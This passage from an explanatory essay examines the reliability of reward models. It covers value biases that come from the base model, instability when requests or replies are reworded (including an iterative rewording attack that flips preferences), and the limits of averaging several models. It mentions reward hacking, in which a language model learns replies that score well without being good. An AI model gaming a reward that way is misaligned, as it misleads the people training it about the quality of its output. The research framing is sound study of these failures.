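Here π(*y*) is the probability that a language model gives the answer *y*, and β is again the strength of the penalty. They weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model was likely to use couldn't dominate the results. "Freedom" then had the highest score of more than 85,000 words and symbols, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models may not remove it.

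The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With subsets of another dataset, containing 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the models close together.

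That figure may not apply to other models. In a smaller follow-up, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another team's two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model, which could explain why the gap lasted.

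These controlled runs are the best evidence here that the same preferences can produce reward models with different values. They used fixed random seeds, so they can't show how much two Llama-based models would differ. But the difference in values also appears in the original language models' word probabilities, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Neither cause fully accounts for the result. The gap shrinks with more data, as estimation error should, but it isn't random, because each family of language models leans in a consistent direction. A plausible explanation is that labellers seldom have to choose between freedom and love, so their comparisons give little guidance on that trade-off and the reward model keeps its base model's leanings. If so, the developer settles the trade-off by choosing a base model, probably without meaning to.

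If so, a few thousand comparisons that set freedom against love might do more than 100,000 general ones. Christian and colleagues varied the source and number of comparisons, but not how often the comparisons involved this conflict. They also tested only single words, so their results don't show how often the choice of base model would change which of two full replies scores higher.

### The same request in different words

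A single reward model can also give inconsistent scores. It calculates each score from the exact text of the request and the reply, so rewording the request can change the score even if the meaning stays the same.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested reward models on 1,097 sets of four replies that differed in style. For each reply, language models wrote a request that the reply suited better than the other three did, then paraphrased the request twice. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suited someone who wanted precise legal wording, and a long, casual one suited a safety workshop for teenagers. The most consistent scalar reward models ranked all four replies in the same order for all three phrasings in only 58% to 60% of cases.

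This measure is strict, because four replies form six pairs and swapping any one of them counts as a failure. If swaps were independent, a rate of 58% would mean that about 91% of pairs kept their order across all three phrasings. Some paraphrases may also have changed the request slightly, although the researchers removed those that a similarity check flagged. The results show that rewording can reverse the order of a pair, but it probably does not for most pairs.

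Language models that ranked all four replies at once were much less stable. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the same ranking for all three phrasings less than 2% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter model did so 16% of the time, even though it was about as accurate as the best scalar model.

RMGAP also helps separate the two causes, because each request indicates which style the user wants and leaves little to trade off. The most accurate scalar model scored the suitable reply higher in only 70% of pairs, and ranked it first of the four 49% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. Reward models evidently make many errors even when the request makes clear which qualities matter.

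Rewording the replies can reverse a preference too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the words with the most influence on each reply's score, has GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the preference flips. In one example, a person says they feel better when drunk. The reward model at first prefers a reply suggesting deep breathing to one expressing happiness that the person enjoys drinking. After light rewording of both, it prefers the second. Because the method keeps searching until it succeeds, the example shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are.

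Another test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* adds a warning to the better reply that it may be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one. The paper treats the content as unchanged, which is debatable because a false warning makes a reply worse. But the same additions also reversed a preference between a correct and an incorrect date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, and a conflict between values is unlikely to explain that reversal.

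### Averaging several reward models

A common remedy for unreliable scores is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. If each of *n* models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to 10% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 55%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Heads that share a frozen network, or reward models that share a base model, are likely to have correlated errors. Averaging the ten public models would also have left "Universe" far below where the voters ranked it.

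In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to write replies that score well without being good. The title refers to the worry that the members of an ensemble may all make the same mistakes. Later researchers tried using the members' disagreement as well as their average score, for example by making training more cautious about replies whose scores vary a lot.

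Banerjee and colleagues tested one such method with their ten heads. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, 80 times on the average of the heads' scores, and judged the results with a larger public reward model. In 29% of runs, the trained model did worse than the starting model. In another 80 runs, they used a stronger penalty for change wherever the heads' scores varied more. The failure rate fell to 5%, while the average result stayed about the same.

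The 29% shows that averaging ten heads wasn't enough to make training safe, but not whether averaging helped, because there was no comparison with training on a single head. The larger reward model may have made errors, so "worse" here means worse by its standard, not necessarily by people's. The method also measures disagreement by the variance of the raw scores, so it will hold back training on questions where the heads differ only by a constant and agree about every preference. Using the variance of the gaps between answers' scores would avoid this.

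Averaging the scores of separately built reward models raises the problem of scales again. In the 2025 comparison by Christian and colleagues, one model's scores for a set of words had a variance of about 12, while another's scores for the same words had a variance of less than 0.001. A plain average of the two would nearly always agree with the first model, just as kindness determined the choice between the medicine replies on the hundred-point form. Standardising the scores first would make the models' influence more equal, but that is also a choice of weights.

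When the labels don't settle a trade-off, they don't support the compromise that averaging produces. In the conflicting pair from the start of this section, the two models' gaps of 1.7 and −1.1 average to 0.3, so the ensemble scores the more helpful reply higher. Developers who all used this ensemble would make the same choice, but that choice may still misrepresent the labellers' values if the labellers never showed how much caution matters.

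Under Wang's proposal, an agent prefers one option only if every reward model scores it higher, so it would leave this pair unranked. That seems more honest, but if the models disagree mostly because of estimation error, the agent will treat easy questions as hard choices. The proposal would work better with reward models deliberately trained to give the values different weights than with ones that differ only by chance.

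Developers could also ask for labels on the pairs that an ensemble's models disagree on most. Melikidze and colleagues tried a version of this, choosing the most uncertain pairs, and found little benefit for reward models. The RewardBench 2 score rose by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs, a difference just below their threshold for a real effect. Their labels came from an AI judge that scored each reply on four criteria and preferred the one with the higher average. It therefore weighted the criteria equally in every comparison, and the result may not carry over to human labellers, who have no such rule.

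### A test for unsettled trade-offs

None of these experiments tests whether reward models disagree more often about pairs with a conflict than about equally close pairs without one. Researchers could train ten complete reward models from the same base model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and count how often two of the models order each kind of pair differently. Labels like those from Dai and colleagues, who asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, would show which pairs involve a conflict.

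If the models reversed conflicting pairs more often than other pairs with the same average gap, they would probably have learned different weights. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the base model's leanings add to the disagreement. The researchers could then train some models on more comparisons of the usual kind, and others on the same number of extra comparisons in which one reply is more helpful and the other more cautious. Estimation error should fall in both groups, but disagreement from an unsettled trade-off should fall mainly in the second.

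Even with the right comparisons, the labellers might disagree about the trade-off. If half of them put caution first and half put helpfulness first, more data would teach every reward model to predict an even split. The models would then agree almost perfectly, but they would give the cautious response and the helpful one nearly equal scores, even though none of the labellers valued them equally.
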